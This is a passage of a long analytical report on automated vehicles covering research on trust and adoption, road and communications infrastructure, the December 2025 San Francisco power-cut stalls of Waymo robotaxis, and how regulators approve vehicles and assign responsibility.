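Beliefs can also affect intention indirectly. In this model, ease of use makes the car seem more useful (coefficient 0.112), and usefulness raises intention (0.382). The total effect of ease of use is therefore 0.054 + 0.112 × 0.382, or about 0.097. Social influence has by far the largest total effect, 0.825, because the model assumes that it affects all four other beliefs. But the effect could run the other way, since people who already like the idea of an automated car may suppose that their friends would like it too. A survey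 taken at one moment cannot rule this out, so Saravanos treats the paths as associations, not as proven causes.

The answers about usefulness and intention to use also overlap heavily. They scored 0.966 on a measure where 1 means that two ideas are statistically indistinguishable and researchers usually want less than 0.90. People who call a car useful and people who say they would use it may be expressing much the same opinion. This helps explain how the model could account for 82.7% of the variation in intention without including trust. Trust might still matter, since someone who distrusts a car is unlikely to consider it useful.

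### The link between trust and intention

Researchers who measure trust consistently find that it correlates with people's intention to use automated vehicles. *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of 36 studies, found that trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness and perceived risk, with ease of use last. *What Matters Most* (Wiefel, 2020) covered 51 articles and placed trust among the six strongest correlates of intention. *Early bird catches the worm! Meta-analysis of autonomous vehicles adoption* (Gopinath and Narayanamurthy, 2022) pooled 65 studies with 37,076 participants and identified six critical factors: trust, usefulness, attitude, safety, enjoyment and social influence.

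*User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025) combined 107 studies with 20 interviews. Usefulness and trust remained significant for acceptance, while ease of use had little effect. People also worried about losing personal control, a concern that the standard models leave out.

These meta-analyses probably include many of the same surveys, so they are less independent than they look. In both Wiefel's meta-analysis and Gopinath and Narayanamurthy's, results varied with the level of automation and with who owned the vehicle, so no single pooled figure applies equally to a private car and a robotaxi. *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles* (Kaye, Somoray and colleagues, 2021) reports a positive pooled correlation between trust and intention, but most of the studies it reviewed measured acceptance by asking people about it, and pooling cannot remove a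 weakness that the studies share.

An experiment can give stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *A simple model for complex technology*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025) surveyed 1,250 people about shared automated vehicles and reduced the many factors in earlier models to three: trust, usefulness and comfort with sharing. Usefulness had the strongest link with intention to use the vehicles. They also gave randomly chosen groups information intended to raise each of the three factors, but it had no significant effect.

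This result does not refute step 1, because an experiment has to change trust before it can test whether trust changes intention, and a short text apparently could not do that. The result is evidence against the idea that operators can win customers simply by telling them more about the technology. Aasvik and colleagues also note that some pilot projects lowered both trust and willingness to use the vehicles, probably because the technology seemed immature.

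Step 1 is therefore well supported as a correlation. How much intention would rise if trust alone increased is still unknown.

### What travellers in Wuhan said they would choose

There is much less evidence for step 2, partly because few people could use an automated vehicle when most of the surveys took place. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *German Survey Study Found Situational Technical Trust as the Most Influential* (2026) refers to "risk taking behavior", but the 205 participants only answered an online questionnaire about how willing they would be to use an automated taxi.

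In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2026) surveyed people in Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs a large driverless taxi service, Apollo Go. They put its fares at roughly a third of ordinary taxi rates. They approached people at more than 40 pick-up points in October 2024 and ran an online survey in March 2025. They had 336 responses after removing those completed in under seven minutes. About 60% of the respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, more than 80% were aged 20 to 39, and 63% had at least a bachelor's degree.

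Each person ranked four ways of travelling for each of ten trips of between 4 and 18 kilometres. In one example, a robotaxi took 19 minutes and cost 10.42 yuan, a taxi took 18 minutes and cost 12 yuan, and public transport took 34 minutes and cost 2 yuan. A private car was quickest, at 11 minutes, but cost 19.74 yuan. Cai and Wang measured adoption as the number of trips for which a person ranked the robotaxi first. About half of the people ranked it first for at least five trips.

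The respondents also rated 25 statements. About 66% agreed that robotaxis were safe, 59% that use by friends and family positively influenced their choice, and 77% that seeing robotaxis in widespread use increased their trust. Some 78% supported government funding to promote them, yet 77% thought that current legislation and oversight were insufficient. Only 36% would continue to ride frequently if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary taxis, and 34% would not. (The published percentages correspond to 305 people, not 336, a difference that Cai and Wang do not explain.)

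They grouped the statements and some personal details into six factors and estimated how each was linked to the number of robotaxi choices.

| Factor | Main content | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and policy support | Safety, reliability, data security, public funding, favourable policies | Negative |
| Performance | Speed, punctuality, waiting times, fares | Negative |
| Behavioural intention | Regular use, recommending robotaxis, use by friends and family | 0.29 (*t* = 0.42) |
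| Cost sensitivity | Continuing to ride at equal or higher fares | 0.79 (*t* = 0.44) |
| Lifestyle | Car ownership, driving experience, age | Negative |
| Education | Education, income | Negative |

Cai and Wang conclude that cost sensitivity and intention have the strongest positive influence on adoption, but their numbers do not support this. A *t*-value compares an estimate with its uncertainty, and researchers normally look for a value of about 2 or more. If a factor had no link with people's choices, chance alone would produce a *t*-value at least as far from zero as 0.44 about two times in three. The model as a whole fits the data well, but that does not make each coefficient reliable.

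The name "cost sensitivity" is misleading too. People scored high on this factor if they would keep riding at equal or higher fares, which suggests they were less sensitive to cost.

The negative coefficient also does not show that trust discourages use. The model compares people with the same level of intention, so if trust works by raising intention, as in step 1, this comparison removes most of its effect. The trust factor also includes support for public funding, and the model cannot separate the two. Nor is there a separate estimate for social influence, because the statement about friends and family fell under the intention factor and the one about widespread use fell under the trust factor.

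The Wuhan study therefore leaves step 2 largely untested. It used realistic fares and journey times, and many respondents had experience with the service, but it measured only hypothetical choices. Matching respondents' answers to their later bookings would have been a much better test.

### How robotaxi users came to trust the service

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in China who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months, some of them once and one more than 100 times. The researchers also took 22 rides.

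The interviewees took their first ride mainly because of low fares, recommendations from people they knew, and curiosity. One, who went because a classmate suggested it, said a trip that cost around 30 yuan by taxi cost only seven or eight with Apollo Go.

Some of them came to trust the cars later. The most frequent rider had worried at first that the car might lose power or its data signal, but relaxed after many trips without either problem. Another assumed that any service allowed on the market must have met a certain standard. A third was reassured that companies had opened the service city by city, in some places starting with a safety operator on board. Cautious driving and the absence of bad news also helped.

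When operators suspended the service in extreme weather, one interviewee took it as a sign that they were avoiding the system's limits instead of extending them. A safety engineer, though, might see the same decision as a good reason to trust the service.

Many of the complaints were about convenience. Interviewees described long waits, fixed pick-up points that could be a ten- or twenty-minute walk away, and cars that drove too cautiously for anyone in a hurry. Someone who trusts robotaxis completely might still take an ordinary taxi for these reasons.

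These accounts suggest that use can produce trust, the reverse of step 1. Cai and Wang describe a field test in South Korea in which a good experience of automated taxis also raised trust and perceived usefulness. But Deng and He interviewed only people aged 19 to 29 who had already ridden in a robotaxi, so the interviews cannot show how many people are too frightened to try one.

### Widespread fear and growing use

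General surveys do include such people, and find a lot of fear. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 13% of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and about six in ten were afraid to. AAA also found that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. The share willing to trust the vehicles had been 9% a year earlier and, according to Kelley Blue Book, 15% in 2022. The 2025 survey had only 888 respondents, so the rise from 9% to 13% is barely larger than sampling error could produce.

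Among U.S. licensed drivers who knew at least something about vehicle automation, comfort with robotaxis and privately owned fully automated cars declined from 2019 to 2025, while preferences moved towards Level 2, according to the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). In Britain, 73% of people are uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026).

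Meanwhile, use has grown quickly. Apollo Go had provided 17 million rides by November 2025, according to Deng and He, and Waymo's driverless mileage has also risen steeply. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 even as more of them considered using it. An impression of a brand is not the same as trust in its cars, but if general goodwill were the main influence on demand, interest in using Waymo should not have risen while impressions of it worsened.

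An automated taxi service can grow even if most people are afraid to use it, partly because it needs only a minority of them as customers. Suppose that a city has 4 million adults and 60% of them refuse to ride. If the other 1.6 million each took one trip a month, they would make more than 50,000 trips a day, far more than a company with a few hundred cars could provide.

Riders also differ from the rest of the population in age and education. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026, in which about 7% said they had ridden in an autonomous vehicle. The share was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44, 1.1% among those aged 65 and over, and 18.1% among people with graduate degrees. Some respondents may have counted a trip in a friend's partially automated car. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates,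 only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed said they had recently used a driverless service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 24.7% of adults said they would be comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle. The figure was about 72% among people who had ridden in one and 21% among those who had not. These figures imply that roughly four out of five adults who would be comfortable have never ridden. Something other than discomfort must be keeping most of them away, and a likely reason is that commercial services run in only a handful of cities. More than a quarter of past riders would not feel comfortable riding alone, so comfort is not necessary for a first ride, although some of these people may have lost confidence afterwards.

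Two opposite explanations fit the gap between 72% and 21%. Riding may have changed nobody's mind, in which case people who were already comfortable must have been about eight times as likely to ride as everyone else. Or riders may have started with the same attitudes as non-riders, and riding made about half of them comfortable. Both effects probably contributed, but a single survey cannot show how much each did.

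Survey answers also depend on how the questions are worded. A survey usually asks about self-driving vehicles in general, without mentioning a price, a waiting time or an alternative. That is different from choosing, in the rain, between a robotaxi that arrives in four minutes and a more expensive taxi that arrives in fifteen. People who say they would never ride in a self-driving vehicle may mean it, or they may never have faced such a choice.

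For driverless taxis up to 2026, the evidence for step 3 is weak. Low trust clearly keeps some people from riding, but the current number of riders seems to depend more on where services operate and what they cost.

### Where trust may still be decisive

Defenders of the trust argument can reply that early riders are the easiest to win. As services reach more cities, fewer people will stay away for lack of access, and a growing share of non-riders will be people who are afraid. Cheap fares may also be temporary. If operators raise them to the level of ordinary taxis, passengers will need another reason to prefer a car with no driver. On this view, trust determines the eventual size of the market even if it does not control growth today. In *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, Broderick (2026) reports that the public may be warming to the technology, but many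 people are unwilling to hand over control completely.

Buying an automated car takes more trust than riding in an automated taxi. A passenger can try a single taxi journey for seven yuan, while a buyer commits a large sum and expects to use the car for years, often with family on board. The AAA Foundation's finding that drivers have moved towards Level 2 may reflect this difference, or simply the fact that Level 2 cars are on sale and fully automated ones are not. Kenesei et al. (2025) argue that acceptance depends on perceived rather than actual risk. If so, a good safety record will not persuade people to buy automated cars unless they believe it.

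Reactions to crashes also support the argument. The share of American drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in 2018, after several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites research in which news of a crash reduced trust especially among people who had favoured the vehicles, some of whom stopped posting positive messages. It also cites a survey in which 41% of respondents gave lack of trust as a reason not to consider the vehicles.

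The 2018 crashes probably caused much of the rise in fear, given the timing. But hardly anyone could ride in a driverless taxi then, so the poll could not show whether fear reduced use. A major crash today would be more informative, provided the operator kept running the same number of cars. If it suspended the service, the number of rides would fall regardless of how people felt.

### How to separate cause from correlation

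Researchers could at least establish whether trust or use comes first by surveying the same people repeatedly, starting before a service opens in their city. If trust comes first, people with higher initial trust should be more likely to take a first ride, even among those who live in the same district and have similar incomes. If trust follows use, it should rise mainly after that ride. Something else, such as enthusiasm for new technology, could still cause both.

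Random assignment deals with this problem. To measure the effect of riding on trust, researchers could give free-ride vouchers to a randomly chosen half of a sample. In an invented example, 30% of people with vouchers and 5% of those without take a ride. Later, 31% of those with vouchers and 26% of those without feel comfortable. The vouchers raised riding by 25 percentage points and comfort by 5. If they affected comfort only through riding, then among people who rode because of the voucher, the ride made about 20% (5/25) comfortable.

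Testing the effect of trust on use is harder, because researchers have to change trust without changing the fare, the waiting time or the car. They could show an independent safety record to a random half of an app's new users, check that it raised their trust, and compare the two groups' paid bookings over several months. Aasvik and colleagues' experiment suggests that raising trust would take something stronger than a short text.

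An operator could also measure people's trust and then offer them randomly chosen discounts. If a 20% discount attracted wary people as readily as confident ones, low trust would seem to be a modest obstacle that a lower price could overcome. If wary people refused even free rides, that would greatly strengthen the case that low trust is the main barrier, at least for them.

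## What automated vehicles need from roads, maps and communications

Driverless taxis run in only a few cities, which probably keeps more people from riding than distrust does. Where they can run depends partly on infrastructure, including roads, mobile networks and the operators' depots.

### Four kinds of infrastructure

| Kind | Examples | What the vehicle uses it for | What happens when it fails |
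|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Lane markings, signs, signals, places to stop | Keeping its lane, giving way, stopping clear of traffic | The car loses its lane, has to negotiate a dark junction, or stops in a live lane |
| Digital | Detailed maps, satellite positioning, live notices of road works | Locating itself, planning a path | The car plans a path through a closed lane, or has to work out the new layout from its sensors |
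| Communications | Links to other vehicles, roadside units and the mobile network | Learning of hazards out of sight, reaching remote staff | The car has only its own sensors and may wait for an answer that does not come |
| Operational | Remote assistance, depots, roadside crews, contacts with police and road operators | Resolving doubtful situations, recovering stopped cars | Cars stand still until someone answers or arrives |

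Private cars and fleets rely on roads, maps and communications to different degrees. Worn lane markings are a bigger problem for a Level 2 car, which typically follows them with a camera, than for a driverless taxi with a detailed map. The taxi depends more on its operator's remote staff and roadside crews.

Robotaxi companies use remote staff to varying degrees (Insurance Journal, 2025). *Automated driving regulations* (Sever and Contissa, 2024) distinguishes remote assistants, who advise the car, from remote drivers, who control it. This difference matters most when the data link fails. A car that needs a remote driver has to stop at once, while a car that only receives advice can continue until it needs advice.

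The need for charging depots is easy to overlook. Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Even a car that drives well cannot reach a charger when it is stuck in gridlock.

### Lane markings and machine vision

Road agencies have tested which markings cameras can follow, and their results partly conflict. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, ran trials on and off public roads. *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles* reports that contrast between the line and the surrounding surface was critical. Line width, lane width and the continuity of the marking also affected performance.

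Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT, 2025) collected data with four vehicle sensor systems and found no evidence that line width, contrast pattern or the ratio of stripe to gap made any difference. However, the systems lost track of some lower-quality markings and often made unintended lane shifts at turn lanes and motorway ramps where no dotted line continued across the opening. This is probably because the edge line bends away with the ramp, so the camera has nothing else to follow.

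The Minnesota data showed only whether a system was tracking the lane. They could not reveal a slight improvement in tracking from wider lines, so they do not refute the Australian finding on width. MnDOT's researchers still recommended considering 6-inch lines, and lengthening the stripes from 10 feet to 12.5 feet in every 50, which raises the painted share from 20% to 25%. The vehicle tests alone give little support for either change. They give much better support for the recommendations to keep markings in good condition and to paint dotted extensions at ramps and turn lanes.

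A vehicle's ability to track lane lines does not necessarily prevent crashes. Austroads' *Implications of Pavement Markings for Machine Vision* (2020) reports that lane-keeping assistance, which steers briefly when a car drifts, improves safety, especially on rural roads. Cicchino found that BMW's partial automation, which steers continuously, had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes. Better lane markings may therefore do more for lane-keeping assistance than for partial automation.

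### The ISAD scale

Road operators can supply more than markings. In *Road infrastructure support levels for automated driving*, Carreras, Daura and colleagues (2018) proposed a scale for this other support, now usually called ISAD (infrastructure support for automated driving). They worked for the motorway operators ASFINAG in Austria and Abertis Autopistas in Spain, and developed the scale within INFRAMIX, an EU-funded research project. Each level adds to the one below it.

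| Level | Name | What the road operator supplies | Data link |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Conventional infrastructure | Nothing digital, so the vehicle must recognise road layout and signs itself | None |
| D | Static digital information | A digital map with fixed signs, sometimes with physical landmarks for positioning. The vehicle must still recognise traffic lights, short-term road works and variable signs | Occasional |
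| C | Dynamic digital information | Variable signs, warnings, incidents and weather in digital form | Every few seconds |
| B | Cooperative perception | Real-time data on individual vehicles from roadside sensors | Within milliseconds |
| A | Cooperative driving | Advice to vehicles on speed, gaps and lanes, to improve the flow of traffic | Within milliseconds |

The levels apply to sections of road, not to whole networks. A complex motorway junction with its own sensors might be at level B or A, the motorway on either side at C, and a country road nearby at E. In 2018 ASFINAG had a 20-kilometre test site near Graz that could already provide level C, with radar that supported level B. Abertis was preparing a 20-kilometre site in Spain for level C, with 100 sensors and at least ten roadside units.

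The main argument for levels C and above is that they inform a vehicle about the road beyond the range of its own sensors. Carreras and colleagues put that range at 200 to 300 metres along the road and said that roadside data could extend it to 700 or 800 metres. At 130 km/h a car covers 300 metres in about eight seconds, but the United Nations regulation requires ten seconds' warning before a Level 3 handover. A car relying only on its own sensors at that speed therefore could not give the driver full warning of a closed lane. With 700 metres it would have about 19 seconds. AustriaTech's *Automation & Infrastructure* (2020) accordingly presents reducing handovers to the driver as a main purpose of the scale.

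ISAD measures what a road supplies, not whether it makes anyone safer. Its levels are also independent of SAE's. Although the scale's promoters had equipment to justify, they did not claim that automated cars could not drive without it. Carreras and colleagues say that a Level 3 car does not need a level B road. Harrer (2019), presenting the scale to European stakeholders, went further and held that automated vehicles must be able to drive on level E roads, with the higher levels adding comfort, safety and capacity.

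The five levels also leave out much of what a stranded car needs, such as a shoulder to stop on or a signal with backup power. FAME's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving (ISAD)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, lists the physical road's state of repair as one potential dimension of the scale. According to the entry, ASFINAG's database now assigns the classes automatically and could in future raise or lower them as conditions change. A fixed grade can mislead because a level C section drops to level E while its data link is down.

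### Why temporary road works are hard

A map is most likely to be wrong where the road has changed temporarily. *Road Infrastructure Support Levels for Automated Driving (ISAD)*, an ASFINAG presentation (Erhart, 2021), gives local road works and bad weather as examples of gaps in an operational design domain. For example, a car may be able to drive itself along a whole motorway except for a short stretch under repair.

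A work-zone data feed is meant to warn the car before it gets there. It usually works in four steps.

1. The road authority or its contractor records the planned closure, including its location, lanes and dates.
2. Equipment on site, such as an arrow board or trailer with a satellite receiver, reports when the closure really starts and where it is.
3. The authority publishes the combined record in a standard format that computers can read. Many American agencies use the Work Zone Data Exchange, and European ones use DATEX II.
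4. A map company or fleet operator downloads the feed every few minutes, matches each closure to its own map, and sends cars round it or tells them to expect it.

In AustriaTech's example, a car might receive an instruction to use lane 2 because of a construction site 500 metres ahead in lane 1. At 100 km/h, that gives the car 18 seconds to change lanes.

Roadworks notices can be inaccurate or incomplete. Without equipment on site, the road authority knows only the plan, and crews start late, finish early or move along the road during the day. A position error of four metres puts the closure in the wrong lane. Emergency repairs may be over before anyone has recorded them. Even a perfect notice does not include the hand signals of a worker who waves one line of traffic through and holds back another.

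An outdated roadworks notice causes a needless detour, but a missing one can send a car towards people in the road. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 closures a month and the feed lists 95% of them. The cars would still meet 50 without warning, so they must be able to recognise cones, barriers and blocked lanes themselves, as Waymo's recent entries into closed freeway lanes suggest.

### Connected vehicles and the p² problem

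Vehicles can also warn each other by radio. A vehicle that brakes hard round a bend could alert those behind before their sensors detect anything, but only if both sender and receiver have the equipment. If a share *p* of vehicles have it and they meet at random, the chance that both vehicles in an encounter have it is *p*². With a roadside unit, only the passing vehicle needs the equipment, so the unit can serve a share *p* of those that pass.

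| Vehicles with the equipment | Encounters that link two of them | Passing vehicles a roadside unit can serve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% |

About 71% of vehicles would need a vehicle-to-vehicle radio before half of all encounters were between two equipped vehicles. If owners replace 5% of vehicles each year and every new one has the radio, reaching that share would take about 14 years. The first buyers have good reason not to buy the radio, because they would rarely meet another vehicle it could communicate with.

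Direct links between vehicles work only when both vehicles have radios. Roadside units avoid this problem, but they only help where they are installed. If a share *p* of vehicles have radios and a share *q* of junctions have units, an average vehicle gets messages at *pq* of the junctions it crosses, which exceeds the *p*² of vehicle pairs that can communicate whenever *q* is larger than *p*. When only 20% of vehicles have radios, equipping 30% of junctions would reach more traffic (6%) than links between vehicles (4%). The *p*² formula assumes that vehicles mix at random, so it understates the links within a taxi fleet, whose cars often meet each other in a small area.

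More usefully, a roadside unit with its own sensors can report pedestrians and cars that have no radio. In *UrbanIng-V2X*, Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They recorded data from two vehicles and seven sensor poles at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, and trained software to find road users in the combined laser scans. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections.

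At a junction absent from the training data, software that detected objects using one vehicle's sensors scored 18.3. The best method of combining sensor data from several participants scored 25.5. Another method, in which each participant sent only a finished list of objects, scored 11.1, worse than the vehicle alone, because the software had trouble matching the lists. For pedestrians, sharing raised the score from 0.7 to 4.6, but the software still missed most of them.

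Moving to a new location affected performance more than adding the extra sensors did. One combined method averaged 38.2 at junctions it had trained on and 24.2 at new ones. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues had only about 11 minutes of selected recordings, so a company with more data should do much better at both. Still, a city that tests a system at one junction and then installs it at a thousand others may find that it performs worse there.

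Timing is another difficulty. The laser scanners in Ingolstadt did not all scan an object at the same instant, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could appear up to 0.7 metres out of place. Delays in sending the data would add to that error.

### Does infrastructure determine safe adoption?

The argument that it does can be set out in four steps.

1. An automated vehicle is safe only in the conditions for which its makers designed it.
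2. Its own sensors cannot always establish those conditions, because some hazards are round a corner, out of range or hard to recognise.
3. Roads, maps and data links can supply what the sensors miss.
4. So the quality of infrastructure determines where people can adopt automated vehicles safely.

Shladover and Bishop (2015), in *Road Transport Automation as a Public–Private Enterprise*, give strong support for steps 2 and 3. Driverless airport shuttles could succeed early because their builders kept everything else off the track. Shladover and Bishop argued that a vehicle needs more data about things it cannot see as its surroundings become more complex, and that city streets are the most complex surroundings. European projects of the time took the same view. CityMobil2 ran slow driverless shuttles only on routes that its engineers had altered so that the shuttles' limited sensors could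 detect any obstacle in time to stop. More recently, Snelder, de Almeida Correia and van Arem (2022), in *Automated driving on the path to enlightenment?*, wrote that vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 might need dedicated infrastructure.

Driverless fleets have grown on ordinary streets. California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) recorded fewer than 10,000 miles of driverless passenger service per quarter before December 2022, over a million in the autumn of 2023 and over two million in the quarter ending in May 2024. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo began its service without waiting for cities to install roadside sensors, and it started on the streets that were thought to need them most.

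This reply refutes the claim that safe adoption requires special roadside equipment. Infrastructure still matters, since Waymo's cars use paved streets, working signals and a mobile network that other people built. The company also made its own maps and hired its own remote staff, which moved much of the infrastructure cost from the public budget to its own. Waymo also chose where to start. The International Transport Forum, a transport policy body linked to the OECD, expects modest forms of automation to dominate the near future in the environments most able to support them. Success in those environments is poor evidence of how well automated vehicles would perform on a snowy rural road.

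Step 4 is more defensible once it separates three needs.

An automated vehicle needs at least a passable road, rules it can recognise and a way to locate itself. The driverless taxis that companies now run also need a map and a mobile link. Most large cities in rich countries already have the public infrastructure these vehicles need.

Infrastructure probably limits private automated cars more than it limits automated taxis. Shladover and Bishop cite the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's contrast between "everything somewhere", a highly capable service in a small area, and "something everywhere", a more limited function on any road of a given type. A taxi company can survey one city and keep its map current, while a carmaker that sells cars across a continent depends on the road markings, signs and work-zone records of thousands of authorities.

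To fail safely, automated vehicles depend on things that contribute little to an ordinary trip, such as a hard shoulder, spare staff or a telephone line that someone answers. An operator could therefore go without them for years with no apparent loss. Sweden's Drive Me project, which planned to test Level 3 cars on a chosen route in Gothenburg, included safe harbours along the shoulder where a car could park if its driver ignored a request to take over.

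### American cars and Chinese roads

American companies have mostly designed automated vehicles to rely on their own sensors and computers. In 2017 the federal government proposed requiring new cars to have radios for exchanging safety warnings, but it withdrew the plan in 2023. Public funding for connected roads has been modest. In 2024, for example, the Department of Transportation awarded almost $60 million for projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah.

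China has gone further in equipping roads as well as cars. In 2024 five ministries selected 20 cities and groups of cities for a three-year trial of "vehicle-road-cloud integration". Cameras, radar and laser scanners at junctions detect traffic, nearby computers process the data, and a city platform combines it with signal timings and sends the result to vehicles. The aim is ISAD level B, with some features of level A.

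The planned budgets are large. Beijing invited bids for a project worth about 9.9 billion yuan, covering some 6,050 junctions. If all the money went to junctions, each would cost about 1.6 million yuan, or roughly $230,000. Wuhan approved a 17 billion yuan programme that also included other facilities, such as smart parking. Actual spending may differ.

The safety results are much less clear than the costs. Wuhan is in the trial and has a large driverless taxi service, but Baidu's taxis carry their own sensors, so the service's growth does not show how much the roadside equipment contributed. A city could measure this by sending roadside data to the same cars on randomly chosen days and comparing hard braking, near-misses and delays at equipped junctions on days with and without the data. Crashes would probably be too rare to give an answer quickly.

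Carmakers have little reason to rely on roadside equipment that covers a few thousand junctions, because their cars must also work at all the others. The equipment adds less once cars can work without it. The best argument for it is that a sensor on a pole may see behind a parked lorry, which no sensor on a car can see through. Shladover and Bishop also point out that the right design depends on the goal, since reducing congestion and energy use requires cooperation between vehicles and roads, while a driver's comfort does not. If China's programme improves traffic signals for everyone, it could repay some of its cost even if it doesn't make taxis safer.

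### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis stalled at dark traffic signals. Videos cited by Fortune (2025) showed Waymo cars stopping in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved round them.

The timing suggests that the cars could cope without working signals. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) stated that signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. The cars treated each dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

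The trouble came from a precaution in the software, which sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed and kept the car waiting for the answer. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It had already begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power.

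An invented example shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal every two minutes of driving, and 70 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If cars request help at one signal in ten, there are about 40 requests a minute, and about 20 cars are stopped at any moment. If cars request help at every signal, with the same cars and workers, a queue grows until only 280 cars are still moving and requests have fallen to the 140 a minute that the workers can answer. The other 520 cars are stopped, each for nearly four minutes at a time.

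Waymo reported in its filing that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of needing outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority and others reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars stopped more than once, as a Waymo spokesperson explained to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo also says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Given the 7,000 crossings, there was at most about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, and probably fewer.

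In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, about 63 in all. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved, but Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that city responders had become "default roadside assistance". Her staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Since July 2026, a state law has required operators to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

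The Transportation Authority reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Crash rates don't include such delays, which can be fatal. A human driver can also block an ambulance, but the Waymo cars all wait for the same 70 people.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, called the episode a failure of operational management and not of the cars' software, Fortune reported. That is largely right, since the cars could cross dark junctions but there were too few people to answer their requests for confirmation. But the cars sent those requests because their software was cautious. Waymo acknowledges that it set its confirmation rules during early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

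Lost mobile connections may have added to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also affected mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could obstruct the response to an earthquake or fire. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections. Hiring more remote staff would not help if the network failed completely, as it could in an earthquake.

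Waymo has since added a staff alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should work even if the network later fails, as long as the cars receive the blackout notice first. Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave the city no numbers. At the hearing, it would not commit to linking its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, which would work much like a work-zone feed for emergencies.

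Driving more decisively at dark signals is also risky, because police often direct traffic there by hand, as they did that night. A car that treats the junction as a four-way stop may go when an officer is telling it to wait. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 partly because of how it handled junctions under manual traffic control.

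*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a storm flooded streets in the city that same month, several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service again. A notice about traffic signals losing power does not help a car facing deep water. A city could test readiness more generally with a drill in which a large part of the fleet stops at once, for any reason, while the mobile network is down, and measure how long the operator takes to clear the streets.

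## How rules admit automated vehicles and assign responsibility

A company that wants to run driverless taxis needs permission from several authorities, and even a full set of permits does not settle who pays if a taxi injures someone. Lawmakers have to deal with four questions:

- May the maker sell the vehicle? National and international vehicle rules cover this.
- May the vehicle operate in this place? States, cities or transport ministries decide, usually through permits.
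- Who is the driver? Police need to know who answers for speeding or running a red light.
- Who pays for harm? Courts and insurers decide this under liability law.

A state can restrict where a driverless car operates without changing the car's status under federal rules. When California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, they remained lawful vehicles under federal rules and could still use other streets.

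### Approval before sale and correction afterwards

| Instrument | Who decides | Main evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The maker | Its own tests against published standards | Before sale, with official checks later |
| Type approval | A public authority | Tests of a sample vehicle, documents, audits of the maker | Before sale |
| Operating permit | A state, city or ministry | Test record, insurance, emergency plans | Before service starts and while it runs |
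| Recall | The maker, or a regulator by order | Crashes, complaints or data that reveal a defect | After sale |

The United States uses self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA may later test some of them and order a recall if they fail. In Europe, Japan and China, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

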